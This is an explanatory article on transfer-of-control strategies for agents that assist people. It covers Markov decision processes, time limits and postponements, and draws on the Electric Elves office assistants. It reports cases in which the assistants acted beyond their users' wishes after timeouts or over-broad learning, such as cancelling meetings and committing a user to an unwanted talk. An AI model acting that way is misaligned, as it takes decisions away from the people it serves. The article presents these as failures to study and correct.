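# When an Agent Should Hand Control to a Human or Another Agent: Markov Decision Processes for Transfer of Control in Teams

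## What is being decided when an agent hands over control?

Adjustable autonomy means that how much an agent decides for itself can change during a task. The agent may be a planetary rover, a life-support controller or a program that manages somebody's calendar. The user, another system or the agent itself may make the change. *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* (Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, 1998) contrasts this with the usual arrangement, in which designers fix an agent's independence in advance and give the user, at most, a switch between automatic and manual. An agent that adjusts its own autonomy needs a way to work out when somebody else should decide.

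A software assistant has a user who is due at a meeting at three o'clock. At five to three, the user is not in the building, and the other attendees want to know whether the user is coming. The assistant can tell them yes, tell them no, message the user and wait, or postpone the meeting by 15 minutes. The user almost certainly knows the answer better than the assistant does, but may be driving or in another meeting with the phone off. Every minute without an answer wastes the other attendees' time.

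Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) took this as their main example in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*. It came from an assistant system used in their research group at the University of Southern California. Asking the user is a transfer of control, in which the assistant gives another person or agent the right to make one particular decision and may later take that right back. The requirement that everybody arrive at the same time is a coordination constraint, which ties one team member's part to the others'. Other coordination constraints govern the order of tasks or their total cost. Postponing the meeting is a coordination change, written D, which alters the constraint at some loss, usually to gain time.

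Scerri and colleagues gave what they believed was the first formal definition of the problem. An agent, A, has a role, ρ, in a team's joint activity, α, and coordination constraints, ≍, connect that role to the other members' roles. Performing the role requires a decision, d, which any member of a set, E, of people and agents can make. E normally includes A, and its members need not belong to the team. The definition also covers very different jobs, including one in which an agent ran an auction to find a speaker for the group's research meeting.

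| Element | Attending a meeting | Finding a speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Joint activity, α | The attendees meet | The group holds its research meeting |
| Role, ρ | Get the user there at the scheduled time | Run the auction for the speaker's slot |
| Constraints, ≍ | Everybody arrives together | The most capable willing person gets the slot, with time to prepare |
| Decision, d | Will the user attend at that time? | Close the bidding and name a speaker, or wait for more bids? |
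| Who can decide, E | The user, the assistant | The human team leader, the auctioneer agent |

The agent can transfer control to any member of E, as often and for as long as it likes, or it can change the coordination constraints. It chooses the moves that give the team the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. Postponement is a serious option for the meeting, but barely an option when choosing a speaker, because rescheduling the whole research meeting would be too disruptive.

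The problem is hard because an agent that transfers control has no guarantee of when an answer will come or how good it will be. If the agent sends its request by email, the user may have control of a decision without knowing it, and the agent may not know whether the user has read the email.

An agent deciding whether to hand over control has to balance three goals: making good decisions, rarely interrupting the user, and keeping the team coordinated. If it cared only about the quality of the decision, it would ask the user whenever the user knows more. Users would soon tire of the interruptions, so the agent also has reason to ask seldom. Most research before 2002 dealt with the tension between these two goals. Scerri and colleagues added coordination, which can suffer whether the agent waits or guesses. Waiting for a good answer can leave colleagues stranded, but if the agent guesses and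 wrongly announces that its user is not coming, the others may go ahead without somebody they needed.

### Markov decision processes

The assistant also faces this choice more than once. If the user has not answered by three o'clock, it must decide again with less time left and more people waiting, so what it should do at five to three depends on what it would do at three. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a standard model for choices like this. Its states describe the possible situations, such as "three o'clock, no answer yet", and in each state the agent picks an action. A transition probability is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. A reward, which can be negative, is a number for what the agent gains or loses by the action.

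In a Markov model, the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The modeller decides what goes into a state, so it can include any relevant history. For example, if a third postponement annoys people more than the first, the state has to include the number of postponements so far.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. To solve an MDP is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, and one common method, value iteration, amounts to working backwards from the end. Write V(s) for the best total the agent can expect from state s onwards, R(s, a) for the reward of taking action a there, and P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that s′ comes next. Then

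V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all possible next states. If the later values are known, the earlier ones follow.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the user's own decision is worth 10 to the team and the assistant's guess is worth 6. Once asked, the user has a 50% chance of answering in any five-minute period. The team loses 1 from having no decision between 2:55 and 3:00, and 3 between 3:00 and 3:05, when people are already sitting in the room. At 3:05 the assistant must decide, whatever has happened.

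We can find the best policy by working backwards from 3:05. If no answer has come by then, the assistant can only guess, which is worth 6. At 3:00, again with no answer, guessing is worth 6 and waiting is worth −3 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 5, so the assistant should guess, and the value of that state is 6. At 2:55, guessing is still worth 6, but asking is worth −1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 7. The best policy is therefore to ask at 2:55 and, if no answer has come by 3:00, to take control back and decide alone.

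Real problems have far more states, and an agent can sometimes return to one it has already left. Value iteration then starts with guessed values and repeats the same update over all the states until the values stop changing significantly. Scerri and colleagues thought MDPs were well suited to transfers of control because these models represent costs, benefits and uncertainty explicitly and account for sequences of future actions.

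### Four reasons to hand over once

Earlier researchers mostly studied the narrower case of a one-shot handover, in which the agent chooses once between deciding alone (A) and handing control to the human (H), with no plan for what to do if no answer comes. Scerri and colleagues identified four rules for making this choice, which differ in what counts as a reason to give up control.

The most developed rule rests on expected utility, and it came from Eric Horvitz's group at Microsoft Research. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, worked out when a computer should interrupt its user with news of an incoming email. An alert is worth the loss that it prevents. If a message loses 2 units of value a minute, and the user would not otherwise look at the inbox for 30 minutes, telling the user now saves 60. Against this stands the cost of the interruption, which depends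 on what the user is doing. The computer can only estimate that, from evidence such as the calendar, the sound in the office and the use of the keyboard. If the user is equally likely to be in a meeting, where an interruption costs 100, or browsing, where it costs 10, the expected cost is 55 and the computer should send the alert. (These figures, too, are only illustrations.)

This is strictly a rule about interrupting people, but Scerri and colleagues cited it as a rule for control, under which an agent transfers a decision if doing so has higher expected utility than deciding alone. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes something closer to a handover. Its system, LookOut, reads an email the user has just opened and estimates the probability, p, that the user wants to schedule something. It can do nothing, ask, or fill in an appointment without asking.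 Each option has one utility if the user wants the service and another if not, so its expected utility is a straight line in p. The points where these lines cross are the thresholds between options.

For example, going ahead might be worth 1, asking 0.8 and doing nothing 0.2 when the user wants the appointment, and 0, 0.7 and 1 when the user does not. With these values, LookOut should do nothing when p, the probability that the user wants the appointment, is below one third, ask when p is between one third and about 0.78, and go ahead when it is higher. The thresholds shift with circumstances: an unwanted window is more disruptive when the user is deep in other work, so LookOut should then need more confidence before it acts. Mutlu, who teaches interaction design at the University of Wisconsin, still presents the scheme to students as a choice to act, ask or wait.

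A cruder rule has the agent hand over control whenever it is too uncertain. Scerri and colleagues attributed this rule to a 1999 paper by James Gunderson and Worthy Martin. Gunderson and Martin's related 2000 paper, *The effects of uncertainty on plan success in a simulated maintenance robot domain*, concerned robots that have to plan in an unpredictable world. The rule ignores how much a decision matters. An assistant may have no idea which sandwich its user would like, but a wrong choice would do little harm. If it is 95% sure that its user will miss a meeting with the head of the division, it may still do well to check, because a mistake would be more serious.

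Potential harm is a better guide to importance, and Scerri and colleagues credited Dorais and colleagues with the rule that a human should have control if a mistake by the machine could do significant damage. The Mars paper is less strict. It describes a rover that crosses dull, safe ground by itself, with a crew member able to take over where the ground turns treacherous or interesting. Its main argument is that a controller that can call for help is simpler to build than one that can cope with everything. The paper also treats harm as a reason to limit human control, because the rover's software should stop an operator from accidentally draining the batteries or tipping the vehicle over.

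The last reason is that the agent cannot do the task alone. Ferguson, Allen and Miller (1996), in *TRAINS-95*, built an assistant that helps a manager route trains between North American cities. They deliberately limited its planner to route segments of fewer than four hops so that the manager would have to join in. When a manager wanted to send a train from Atlanta to Syracuse, the system asked for a route. The manager suggested Charleston and Pittsburgh, the system drew a route through Cincinnati and warned of delays there, and the manager changed the route to go through Buffalo. Sixteen students tried the system after a two-minute training video, and 73 of their 80 sessions ended with the routes planned.

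### The missing answer

According to Scerri and colleagues, earlier work commonly assumed that anybody who receives a request for a decision will make it promptly. That is broadly fair, though the systems vary more than this suggests. In TRAINS-95 the assumption holds because the manager is sitting at the screen and talking to the program. Horvitz and colleagues penalized delay, but only the delay before a user looks at the inbox unprompted. In their equations, an alert informs the user as soon as the computer sends it.

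If the user ignores LookOut's question, the system waits for a time that depends on its estimate of how likely the user is to want help, then makes an apologetic gesture and disappears. This works because, at worst, one person has to enter an appointment by hand, and nobody else is kept waiting.

A radio signal takes up to 40 minutes to go from Mars to Earth and back, so Dorais and colleagues avoided depending on people on Earth. A crew member on the planet can steer the rover, and a spacecraft too far away to wait for instructions acts alone. In a simulated arrival at Saturn, the main engine overheated, and the onboard system shut it down and started a backup that it had already prepared. That is sensible for a spacecraft, but it is still a choice between human (H) and agent (A) control. None of these designs includes a way to ask somebody, allow for the chance that no answer comes, and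 weigh the harm the wait does to everybody else.

The omission can change the decision. If the user in the 2:55 example has only a one in ten chance of answering within five minutes, asking is worth −1 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, which is less than the 6 from deciding alone. An assistant that assumes the user will answer promptly values asking at −1 + 10 = 9. It will therefore ask and, because it has no second step, keep waiting while the room fills up.

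Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned and conditional sequence such as HDA, in which the agent asks the human, delays the meeting, then decides alone. They had seen one-shot rules fail in their own office, where response times varied widely. Users took about five minutes on average to respond to a dialog box on their workstation, about an hour on a handheld computer, and about two days when asked whether they wanted to give a research talk.

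## Why did a single handover fail in an office team?

About ten members of a research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute each had a software assistant called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. The Fridays worked as a team to reschedule meetings, find speakers and order lunch for their users. Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues (2002) report in *Electric Elves* that the system, also called Electric Elves, had run around the clock since 1 June 2000. It started with a two-week trial involving five people, five workstations, two handheld computers and one GPS receiver, which Pynadath, Tambe and colleagues describe in an earlier paper with the same main title.

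Friday could look up in the calendar where its user should be, but it could only infer where the user was from workstation activity and, if the user carried one, a GPS receiver. Neither showed what the user intended to do. If the keyboard had been idle for ten minutes, the user might be walking to the meeting or have gone home.

Friday could reach its user through a dialog box on the workstation or a message to a handheld computer or mobile phone. In *Adaptive Agent Integration Architectures for Heterogeneous Team Members*, Tambe, Pynadath and colleagues also let an early version of Friday email somebody who could tell the user in person. A dialog box had almost no cost but was useless if the user was out, while a personal visit was reliable but had a high cost. The paper modelled the chance that a message arrives within time t as 1 − e^(−λt), where a larger λ means a more reliable channel.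 If the user did not acknowledge the dialog box, Friday tried another channel whenever the added chance of getting through, multiplied by the value of the message, exceeded that channel's cost. This calculation covered delivering news, such as a change of time, but not how long to wait for a decision.

Friday made four kinds of decision: whether its user would get to a meeting on time, whether the user was willing to take on an open role such as giving a talk, when to close the auction for such a role, and what, if anything, to order for lunch. In an auction, each Friday agent bid for its user by stating whether the user was able and willing to do the job, so a wrong guess about willingness could commit the user to an unwanted talk.

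### Two decision trees

To avoid setting the right level of autonomy by hand for every user, the group had Friday learn it. They followed the example of CAP, an earlier, successful meeting scheduler that learned its users' preferences with decision trees. A decision tree is a series of questions about a situation, where each answer leads to another question or to a result. For example, a tree might first check whether the user is in the building, then check how soon the meeting starts, and end at "delay by 15 minutes". The group used C4.5, a standard program, to build the trees from past examples.

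Each example recorded about a dozen facts, including the meeting's time and place, the number of people attending and the rank of the most senior attendee. Friday asked what the user would do, and whether it should make decisions of this kind alone in future. C4.5 built two trees from the answers: an action tree, which predicted the user's choice, and a control tree, which predicted whether the user would want Friday to go ahead without asking. If the control tree's prediction was yes, Friday did what the action tree predicted. Otherwise it made a one-shot handover, giving the decision to the user and waiting.

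Tambe and colleagues tested how well Friday could learn when to act alone, using 58 real meetings from users' calendars. They randomly split the meetings five times, each time using 36 for training and 22 for testing. Accuracy usually rose to 91% (20 of 22 meetings), and further examples did not improve it. Users' answers sometimes looked inconsistent for meetings of middling importance. Either the users really were inconsistent, or the recorded facts left out something that mattered to them.

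Scerri and colleagues later called the initial tests promising, and this one was promising as a test of prediction. But it counted every mistake equally, whether the meeting was a chat between colleagues or an appointment with the head of the division. It also ended at the handover, so the score did not depend on whether the user ever replied.

### Waiting without a limit

In actual use, users not replying soon became a problem. When the control tree gave a decision to the user, Friday asked for it and then waited indefinitely. The other attendees waited in the meeting room for word from the missing person's Friday, which could not update them until its user responded.

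The same researchers had already dealt with slow answers in a simulated helicopter evacuation, which Tambe and colleagues describe alongside the office assistant. A team of agents could query a database about missiles along the route, and if there were none, the helicopters could fly lower and faster. When the database took more than 15 seconds to respond, the delay outweighed the value of the information, so the agents skipped the query and had the helicopters fly high. Friday had no comparable rule for when its user was slow to answer.

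Scerri and colleagues later used their own model to estimate the harm from this omission. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the model gave 14.8 for deciding alone (A) and −277 for asking and then waiting forever (H). With the user away from the department, H fell to about −60 million. These figures are products of the model, not measured losses. The model assumes that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, whereas real attendees would eventually give up and leave.

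Performance improved after the group added a time limit. If the user did not respond within five minutes, Friday took the decision back and acted alone, a strategy that Scerri and colleagues write as H(5)A. Taking control back also has a higher value in the model. In the small-meeting case, HA is worth 41.9, compared with −277 for H. The value for HA assumes that the agent takes control back at the best moment, which may not be after five minutes.

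### Four failures

With the time limit in place, the group left the system running day and night. Scerri and colleagues list four of the failures that followed:

- Milind Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director.
- David Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after a request to him timed out.
- One Friday delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
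- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he did not want to give, again after a time-out.

The paper does not say how many decisions went well in the meantime. Pynadath and colleagues, writing while the decision trees were still in use, mention wrongful cancellations in "one or two instances" over a few weeks. They also saw Fridays correctly delay meetings for users who were still driving to work and could not respond, and users found it easier to announce a delay through Friday than to email everybody. So serious mistakes may have been rare, but a single one could waste a whole group's time.

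Scerri and colleagues blame the mistake over the director's meeting on over-generalised learning, because Friday had drawn too broad a rule from its training examples. They mention no unanswered request, so the mistake was to act without asking. Pynadath and colleagues suggested another cause: C4.5 does not consider how much harm different errors do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users cancelled nine out of ten similar meetings in the past. Cancelling correctly gains the team 5, and cancelling wrongly loses it 100. A decision tree that follows the most common outcome will cancel, even though the expected value of cancelling is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5. A one-shot rule that took the harm into account, such as Horvitz's, could have prevented this failure by making Friday ask Tambe. Friday would then have needed something sensible to do if he did not answer.

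In the case of the weekly meeting, Friday did ask Pynadath, but he did not answer within five minutes, so Friday decided alone and wrongly cancelled the meeting. His silence had given Friday little new information about his plans, and the control tree had already marked this as a decision for him. The time limit therefore made Friday act alone in cases where it had learned not to. Postponing the meeting would have slightly inconvenienced the group and given Pynadath longer to respond. Friday was able to postpone meetings, but neither tree weighed the harm of a delay against the risk of a wrong cancellation.

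In the case of the unwanted talk, Friday had over-generalised from a few examples, and it acted on the result when its request went unanswered for five minutes. Users usually took days over such a decision, so five minutes was far too short. Scerri and colleagues prescribe the same remedy as for the weekly meeting, which is to delay the deadline so that the user has more time. There may have been little need to delay anything, because bids for a talk could come in over several days and nobody was waiting in a meeting room.

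Friday delayed the meeting 50 times, five minutes at a time, for a total of about four hours. It applied its learned rule correctly each time. A five-minute delay is reasonable if the user is missing when a meeting is about to start, and five minutes later the situation looks much the same. The inputs that Tambe and colleagues name do not include the number of earlier delays, and without that number a decision tree treats the fiftieth delay like the first. Friday also did not account for the nuisance to the other attendees or plan ahead. If it had compared whole sequences of actions, it would have found that one long delay was better than dozens of short ones.

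### When a time limit works

The time limit fixed the original problem of Friday keeping people waiting indefinitely for its user's reply. It could not help with the director's meeting or the 50 delays, because Friday was acting on its own rules in both cases. When Friday does ask, the value of a time limit depends on how likely the user is to respond in time and how much worse Friday's decision would be than the user's. Scerri and colleagues assumed that the two decisions were sometimes about equally good, and that the user's was sometimes worth about ten times as much because mistakes about important meetings do more harm.

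The table below combines these estimates with their average response times. It assumes, as their model does, that a user who has not yet answered is equally likely to answer in any given minute. The value of the user's decision, 10, is invented, and the results don't include a penalty for the five-minute wait itself.

| Request | Average response time | Chance of an answer within 5 minutes | Expected value if Friday's decision is worth 9 | Expected value if Friday's decision is worth 1 |
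|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialog box on the workstation | 5 minutes | 63% | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| Message to a handheld computer | 1 hour | 8% | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| Invitation to give a talk | 2 days | 0.2% | 9.0 | 1.0 |

If Friday is nearly as good a judge as its user, the time limit does little harm in any of the three cases. If Friday is much worse, the limit works acceptably for a user at a workstation, but in the other two cases it is almost the same as never asking. A longer limit would have helped with the talk, where waiting did little harm. For a meeting, waiting an hour for a reply from a handheld computer would have left colleagues stranded again.

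### Could the decision trees have worked?

Scerri and colleagues conceded that C4.5 might in theory have learned to balance the possible harms and handle the special cases, but only with a very large amount of training data. More meetings of the same kind might not have been enough, since accuracy in the early test had stopped improving by 36 examples. The users' answers showed what they would do and whether they wanted to decide for themselves, but not how much harm a wrong cancellation would do or how long colleagues would have to wait. Meetings with the division director are also presumably rare, so examples of the most harmful mistakes would have built up slowly.

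They also accepted that a decision tree may do well, even with little data, when response times and costs hardly change between decisions, because a single strategy is then always right and the tree only has to learn that one. Their own auctions were steady because they were all for the same kind of meeting and bids arrived in a fairly consistent pattern. The group had built an MDP to decide when to close the bidding, but found they could replace it with three lines of code that followed a fixed HA strategy. In the logs of three auctions, the MDP had closed the bidding with 25%, 14% and 29% of the available time left, and the three lines would have closed it with 26%, 20% and 23% left.

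Meetings varied much more. Scerri and colleagues assigned postponements penalties across a roughly tenfold range. An informal chat was near the bottom, and a full lecture room at five on a Friday afternoon was near the top. Response times also depended on where the user was. The group replaced the trees with an MDP for these decisions, and none of the four failures happened again.

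## How much is a sequence of handovers worth?

An agent that can ask, wait, postpone and take back control needs a way to compare plans made of these moves. Before using an MDP, Scerri and colleagues worked out how much any such plan, or transfer-of-control strategy, is worth to the team. The agent follows the strategy until whoever has control makes the decision, then skips the remaining steps.

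Each action has a letter, and a number in brackets is a time limit in minutes, as in Friday's H(5)A. Without a number, the handover lasts for whatever time gives the highest expected utility. In HDHA, the agent asks the human, postpones the deadline, leaves the human in control longer, and then decides. In ADAH, the agent first tries to decide. If more urgent work keeps it from finishing in time, it postpones the deadline, tries again, and finally hands the decision to a person.

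A strategy starts with a handover, possibly to the agent itself, followed by handovers and coordination changes in any order. With three possible decision-makers, there are 768 sequences of five moves, before choosing when each move happens. The notation does not cover asking two people at once, which Scerri and colleagues left out because they considered it irrelevant to their office.

### Four ingredients

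The value of a strategy depends on four things:

- **Decision quality, Q.** Q_H(t) is the expected value of the human's decision at time t, and Q_A(t) is the same for the agent. It counts both the chance of a mistake and the harm a mistake would do. It can change with time, because people judge better whether they will make a meeting when the meeting is close.
- **Response probability.** Write p(t) for the probability density of a reply at time t, and S(t) for the chance that no reply has come by then.
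- **Wait cost, W(t).** This is the total cost to the team of having no decision by time t. It never falls, and it stops growing at a deadline, after which further delay does no more harm.
- **The coordination change, D.** It gains an amount of time, v, for a fixed cost, c.

A decision at time t is worth its quality minus the wait cost so far. To value a strategy, the agent averages this over all the times at which the decision might come, weighting each by its probability. If the agent can decide instantly, then

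EU(A) = Q_A(0) − W(0)

EU(H) = ∫₀^∞ p(t) [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt

EU(H(T)A) = ∫₀^T p(t) [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + S(T) [Q_A(T) − W(T)]

In the last equation, the integral covers the cases where the human answers before time T. The other term covers the cases where nobody has answered and the agent takes back control.

A coordination change winds the clock back. Suppose the agent postpones a meeting by v minutes at time Δ. The team has already lost W(Δ), and it pays c for the change. From then on, costs build up only as fast as they did v minutes earlier. A decision at a later time t is therefore worth

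quality − W(Δ) − [W(t−v) − W(Δ−v)] − c.

Scerri and colleagues print two of these signs the other way round in their running text, which would make waiting profitable, but their table of equations agrees with the version here. If L(t) stands for everything subtracted from the quality, the value of the longer strategy is

EU(HDHA) = ∫₀^Δ p(t) [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + ∫_Δ^T p(t) [Q_H(t) − L(t)] dt + S(T) [Q_A(T) − L(T)].

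Longer strategies add more terms of the same kind. None of these equations includes a penalty for the interruption itself, which Scerri and colleagues added only in the MDP.

### How long to wait for a reply

The shape of the wait cost matters more than its size, as an example with invented numbers shows. The human's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 4, so a reply gains the team 6. As before, replies arrive at a constant rate of r per minute, however long the user has been silent, so the average reply time is 1/r minutes.

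Suppose first that waiting costs the team a steady w per minute. The equation for H(T)A then simplifies to

4 + (1 − e^(−rT)) (6 − w/r).

The term w/r is the cost per minute times the average reply time, which is the team's expected loss from waiting for an answer. If this is less than 6, the value keeps rising with T and the agent should wait forever. If it is more than 6, any waiting lowers the value and the agent should never ask. With an average reply time of five minutes, a cost of 1 a minute means waiting forever, for a value of 5, and a cost of 1.5 means deciding at once, for a value of 4. A time limit between these extremes is never best, because the agent faces the same choice however long it has waited. After 20 minutes of silence, the expected remaining wait and the cost per minute are the same as at the start, and the agent can't recover the 20 minutes already lost.

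Queueing theory has a matching result. *A model for rational abandonments* (Mandelbaum and Shimkin, 2000) studies callers who wait for a call-centre operator without seeing how long the queue is. If every minute of waiting is equally bad for a given caller, a rational caller in the paper's basic model either hangs up immediately or stays until somebody answers.

The result changes if each minute of waiting adds more to the wait cost than the last. Let W(t) = e^(0.1t) − 1, with t in minutes. The team loses about 0.6 in the first five minutes and about 2.9 between the fifteenth and the twentieth. After T minutes, waiting one more minute adds roughly W′(T), the slope of the wait cost, and brings a chance r of gaining 6. The agent should therefore take control back when W′(T) = 6r.

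| Average reply time | Best time to take control back | Value of HA | Value of H(5)A | Value of waiting forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 24.8 minutes | 9.04 | 7.40 | 9.00 |
| 20 minutes | 11.0 minutes | 5.07 | 4.76 | Unlimited loss |
| 60 minutes | Decide at once | 4.00 | 3.86 | Unlimited loss |

The agent should wait longest for the user who usually answers fastest. It should give somebody who usually answers in five minutes almost 25 minutes, because each extra minute has a good chance of bringing an answer. It should give somebody who usually takes an hour no time at all. Friday used the same five-minute limit for everyone in the office, which is too short for the first user and too long for the second.

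For the quick user, the option to take control back adds only 0.04 to the value, because there is less than a 1% chance that 24.8 minutes will pass without a reply. For the 20-minute user, the option is essential. The wait cost grows faster than the chance of continued silence shrinks, so the expected loss from waiting has no limit. A deadline after which costs stop growing makes the loss finite but still large. Waiting forever is worth about −28 if the deadline is one hour and about −795 if it is two hours. The same effect produces the very large negative values that Scerri and colleagues calculated for waiting forever in their office.

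Their first lemma gives the general condition for ending a strategy with the agent taking control back. Adding this last step improves the strategy if, at any moment before the deadline, the expected cost of leaving control with the human from then on is greater than the amount by which the human's decision is better than the agent's. The condition is more likely to hold when costs grow faster, the human is less responsive or the agent makes better decisions.

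The lemma shows whether the agent should ever take control back, but not when. For the five-minute user, the expected cost of waiting forever first exceeds 6 after about 18 minutes of silence. From then on, deciding immediately is better than committing to wait forever, but waiting until 24.8 minutes and then deciding is better still.

A lot therefore depends on whether harm grows faster as a delay gets longer. Scerri and colleagues chose an exponential cost because a big delay is supposed to be much worse than a small one, and because it kept the mathematics simple. A cost like this is plausible when a room is filling with people, but less so when a request holds up one colleague at a steady rate. In that second case, a one-shot handover is the best choice under the same model.

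### Silence as evidence

Callers do hang up after a while, contrary to the theory, and *Rational Abandonment from Tele-Queues* describes two ways to explain this. One is to make waiting costs grow faster than in proportion to time, as in the exponential example. The other is to add a chance, real or imagined, that nobody will ever answer. The longer a caller waits, the more likely this becomes, which is a good reason to hang up even if waiting costs rise at a steady rate.

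An agent waiting for its user is often in the same position, since the user's phone may be off. Suppose the cost of waiting is again steady, at 0.5 a minute, and replies take five minutes on average. If the user is certainly reachable, the agent should keep waiting until the reply comes. If there is a 20% chance that the request never arrived, the agent should decide alone after about 8.6 minutes without a reply. By then, the chance that the user has the request has fallen from 80% to about 42%, and another minute's wait is no longer worth its cost.

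Scerri and colleagues assumed a constant reply rate, which rules this out, and defended it as a reasonable approximation for people moving around a dynamic environment. The assumption is convenient, but when the main uncertainty is whether the user has seen the request, continued silence makes it more likely that they haven't, and an agent that assumes a constant rate will wait too long.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, apply similar reasoning to an agent's own efforts. Their agents handle purchases for a manager, and one of them may lack a specification, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. It can ask the manager or search old orders, which may or may not contain the answer. If the records contain it with probability p, and each search would then find it with probability α, the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures is

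pα(1−α)^k / [1 − p + p(1−α)^k].

When p and α are both one half, the chance that a search finds the answer falls from 25% on the first search to 17%, 10% and 6% on the next three, because each failure makes it more likely that the answer is not there.

In the 2002 notation, only one party has control at a time, so under H(5)A the agent sits idle for five minutes. The purchasing agent, however, can keep searching while its question is pending, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer before the manager gets to it. For a single agent with nothing else to do, the best policy sets two limits on the number of failed searches, one before it asks and one while it waits. An agent with other work may do better to ask sooner, because it can do that work while it waits for the manager's answer.

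Wang and colleagues assume steady harm from delay and a constant chance that the manager is available. Under these conditions, the 2002 model gives no reason to set a time limit. Their agent never guesses, so the task stays unfinished until someone or something supplies the right answer. Their model therefore suits missing facts better than judgments the agent could make alone, but badly, such as whether a user will turn up.

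### When buying time pays

Under the second lemma, a coordination change (D) is worthwhile if it reduces the expected wait costs by more than its own cost. The reduction depends on how likely the human is to use the extra time.

If the agent in the exponential example postpones the deadline by 15 minutes when it asks, the postponement is worth 0.74 with the five-minute user, 2.10 with the 20-minute user and 0.66 with the 60-minute user, ignoring the penalty for postponing. The quick user will probably answer before the wait does much harm, and the slow one probably won't answer even with the extra time. Scerri and colleagues found the same pattern in their own exponential model, where a D was most valuable when the chance of a reply was neither very low nor very high.

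If postponing lowers the team's utility by 1, the agent should postpone immediately only for the 20-minute user. This raises the value of the strategy from 5.07 to 6.17 and gives the user 26 minutes to answer instead of 11. For the five-minute user, the agent should ask first and postpone only after about 9.5 minutes of silence, which raises the value from 9.04 to 9.15. This user usually answers before then, so the agent rarely has to postpone.

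The values that Scerri and colleagues calculated for their office give less support to coordination changes than their argument might suggest.

| Meeting | Where the user is | A | HA | HDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, user active | Office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small, user active | Away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Small, user active | Meeting room | 14.8 | 39.2 | 39.1 |
| Large, user passive | Office | 14.6 | 30.74 | 30.65 |
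| Large, user passive | Away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 |
| Large, user passive | Meeting room | 14.5 | 25.1 | 23.5 |

Postponing improves on HA in only one case out of six, and only by 0.15. With a large meeting and an absent user, it reduces the value to the team by almost half. Nearly all the benefit in these figures comes from the ability to take control back. However, the calculations assume that users stay where they are, and a delay is most useful to a real assistant when its user is on the way back to the office. They also hold each person's decision quality constant, so they leave out any benefit from what the agent might learn during the extra time.

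### How many postponements?

According to the third lemma, any number of coordination changes can be optimal, depending on the wait costs, response probabilities and decision qualities.

For the 20-minute user, the best number of postponements depends on the penalty for each one. If the agent has to make all its postponements at the start, the first 15 minutes are worth 2.10, the next 15 add 1.38, the next 0.74 and the next 0.37. The agent should therefore postpone once if the penalty is 2, twice if it is 1, and three times if it is 0.5. The gains shrink because each postponement reduces the loss from waiting that the next one can remove.

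That is not enough to stop an agent that can postpone at any time. Suppose every delay carries the same penalty and the user's chance of replying never changes. When a 15-minute postponement ends, the agent is back in the situation in which it chose to postpone. If postponing was right then, it will be right every 15 minutes until the user replies. An agent that solved these equations with a constant penalty could therefore delay a meeting 50 times, as one Friday did.

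Scerri and colleagues solve this by making the penalty for a delay rise with the number of earlier delays, so the agent stops postponing once the penalty for another delay would outweigh its benefit.

Together, the lemmas mean that no strategy is best everywhere and that a longer strategy is not automatically better. Longer strategies do generally fail less badly. When Scerri and colleagues compared HDHA with waiting forever, the value of HDHA fell much less sharply as waiting did more harm and replies became less likely. Longer strategies also give some protection against bad estimates. If an agent expects a reply in five minutes on average, but the true average is 20, it will take control back after 24.8 minutes instead of 11. Its strategy is then worth 3.34 instead of 5.07, which is slightly worse than never having asked but far better than waiting without a limit.

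### Random teams

To check that these results were not specific to their office, Scerri and colleagues generated random teams of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers. Each had a decision quality and a reply rate that were set at random and stayed constant. One agent in every team could decide instantly but made the worst decisions. Wait costs grew exponentially, at a rate that differed from team to team, and the cost and value of a postponement were also random. For each team, the researchers found the strategy with the highest expected utility.

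In 70% of cases it contained more than one transfer of control. Its length depended on how fast wait costs grew:

- When they grew very slowly, most of the best strategies had a single step, in which the agent handed control to the best decision-maker and left it there.
- When they grew fast, most had two steps. The agent gave the best decision-maker a brief chance and then took control back.
- In between, lengths varied much more, and the best strategy often included several transfers and several postponements. Even so, it usually had fewer than eight actions.

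The pattern matches what the lemmas predict. There is no reason to give up on the best judge when waiting does little harm, and no time to try a second one when waiting does a great deal of harm.

The 70% figure is harder to interpret because it depends on the ranges from which the researchers drew their random numbers, and nobody knows how closely those resemble real teams. The set-up also had exponential costs and an agent that was always ready to step in, both of which favour taking control back. With steady costs and the same constant reply rates, an agent that has handed over control has no reason to take it back just because time has passed, so there would be fewer long strategies.

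The experiment also counted the steps in the optimal strategies, not how much the extra steps gained. A two-step strategy is optimal for the five-minute user above, but it beats waiting forever by only 0.04. Some of the 70% may have similarly small gains, while in others the second step may prevent a disaster, as it does for the 20-minute user. The result is good evidence that one-shot handovers are often not optimal, but weaker evidence of how much worse they are.

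### LookOut with a cost of waiting

Scerri and colleagues also applied their model to other people's systems, including LookOut, Horvitz's email scheduling assistant. They treated asking the user as H, and acting and doing nothing as two forms of A, since the program makes both of those choices alone. With no wait cost, their model chose between acting and asking just as Horvitz's did. When they made wait costs grow faster but kept the probability that the user wanted help constant, the best choice changed.

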